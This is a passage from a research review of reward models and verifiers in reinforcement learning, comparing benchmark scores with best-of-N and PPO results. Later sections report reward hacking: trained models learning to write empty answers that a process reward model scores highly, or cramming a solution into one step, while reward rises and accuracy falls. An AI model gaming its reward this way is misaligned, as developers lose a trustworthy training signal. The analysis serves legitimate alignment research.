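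*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) found much closer agreement. Across 17 reward models, the correlations between five benchmarks ranged from 0.89 to 0.98, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. But three of those models were trained on deliberately flipped labels and scored very poorly. A few such outliers can produce high correlations even if the benchmarks differ on which good model is best.

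### Do benchmark gains reach the trained model?

Reward models that score higher on benchmarks mostly also do better at best-of-N selection. Across 113 reward models, Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between a model's RewardBench 2 score and its average result when it picked one of 16 answers.

Reinforcement learning gave a different picture. The team used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning method, to train the open model Tulu 3 8B against 17 reward models. Before PPO, the model averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. Five of the reward models had the same base model, learning rate and single pass through the data, so they come close to a controlled test of data:

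| Reward model's training pairs | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu, first run | 60.0 | 53.6 | 59.5 |
| Tulu, second run | 59.1 | 53.0 | 60.3 |
| Tulu and Skywork | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Skywork only | 65.6 | 49.2 | 58.5 |
| Tulu, flipped labels | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

The Tulu mixture contains 270,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4o, and Skywork's earlier set contains 80,000 curated pairs. Combining them raised the benchmark score by about 8 points but made no clear difference after PPO, where the two Tulu-only runs already differed by 0.8 points. Skywork's pairs alone scored higher than Tulu's on the benchmark but did worse in both practical uses. Malik and colleagues attribute the worse PPO result to a mismatch in prompts, since PPO used prompts from the Tulu mixture.

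Nine reward models matched both the trained model and its prompts and had uncorrupted labels. Their benchmark scores ranged from about 50 to 69, yet the models trained against them finished within 1.2 points of one another. Reward models built on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored up to 72.9 on the benchmark, but the models trained against them reached only 54.5 to 56.4.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) offers an explanation for such failures. A benchmark uses a fixed set of prompts and answers, while reinforcement learning uses the training prompts and whatever answers the model currently writes, so a reward model can be accurate on the benchmark but unreliable during reinforcement learning.

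Better data may still have helped in ways that Malik and colleagues' results don't show. They report the best checkpoint from each run, so a model that improved and later collapsed would still score well.

Skywork's results are more encouraging for the newer benchmarks. Its old 27B reward model and new 4B one score similarly on RewardBench (94.3 and 93.4), but average 67.4 and 75.2 on the six newer benchmarks in the main results. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 34.4 on four chat tests after reinforcement learning with the old reward model and 38.2 with the new one. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 49.0 and 50.2. As with Skywork's 8B reward models, label checking may not account for the gain, and these two reward models were also built on different base models.

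### When the trained model can exploit mistakes

Reinforcement learning exposes verifier errors that other tests rarely trigger. Suppose a verifier gives its top score to a meaningless phrase that appears in only one answer in 1,000. The phrase will appear in fewer than 1% of problems in a best-of-8 test, but reinforcement learning can teach the model to write it every time.

Random verifier errors do less harm than systematic ones, which a model can learn to trigger. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifier errors, explains that when training compares each answer with its group's average, random errors only shrink the signal, much as random flips weaken preference labels. If a yes-or-no verifier rewards 20% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones at random, 70% of the signal is left.

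Studies that train a model against verifiers differing only in their training data are hard to find. *RewardBench 2* includes a few such runs, and two other studies nearly meet this condition.

The first, *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025), trained one reward model on human comparisons with their original labels and another after randomly flipping 30% of the labels. Models trained with PPO against these reward models had win rates of 74.3% and 48.7%, respectively. Scores from an independent reward model kept improving for the model trained with the original labels but fell late in training for the other. Random flips can still produce systematic errors in the reward model. Wu found that random swaps strengthened a reward model's reliance on length, which suggests how random labelling errors could turn into exploitable ones.

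The second study, *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, trained two PRMs from the same 14B base model on the same PRM800K solutions, one with human step labels and one with no labels. Judged against the human labels, the label-free PRM did poorly even on its training data, where it found the first error in 33% of flawed solutions and recognized 65% of correct ones as error-free. Yet the two PRMs' best-of-8 scores were almost identical, at 60.0% and 60.1%.

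The two PRMs behaved very differently as rewards. Training against the human-labelled PRM collapsed within 50 updates for a 7B maths model and after several hundred for a 1.5B one. The models learned to write empty or nearly empty answers, which the PRM scored at about 0.65. Both maths models completed all 532 updates against the label-free PRM with no sign of exploitation. A general 7B model did exploit this PRM, but later and more mildly, by writing one correct opening step and stopping.

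The reward was roughly the lowest step score in the solution, so adding steps could seldom raise it. This probably encouraged solutions that stopped early. Adding rewards for correct final answers on a tenth of the data didn't prevent the collapse with the human-labelled PRM.

To separate the effect of the labels from that of the training method, the researchers trained a third PRM with ordinary supervised training on labels from the label-free PRM. The general 7B model no longer learned to write empty answers, but it put its whole solution into a single long step. This suggests that the labels caused much of the difference, and that more accurate step labels don't necessarily make a safer reward. The human-labelled PRM was still useful if training stopped in time. With it, the 1.5B model averaged 45.8% on three benchmarks just before its collapse, compared with 47.3% for the label-free PRM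 and 43.2% for rewarding final answers alone.

A rising reward doesn't show that training is working. *R-Align* (2026) trained the same 8B model against two verifiers that had comparable benchmark scores but differed in more than their data. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the model's performance kept improving in one and collapsed in the other.

A model can earn more reward while becoming less accurate even without a learned verifier. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a model trained entirely on wrong reference answers earned an average reward 149% higher than one trained on correct answers, while its accuracy got worse. The wrong answers apparently matched mistakes the model already tended to make, so they were easier to reproduce than the correct ones.
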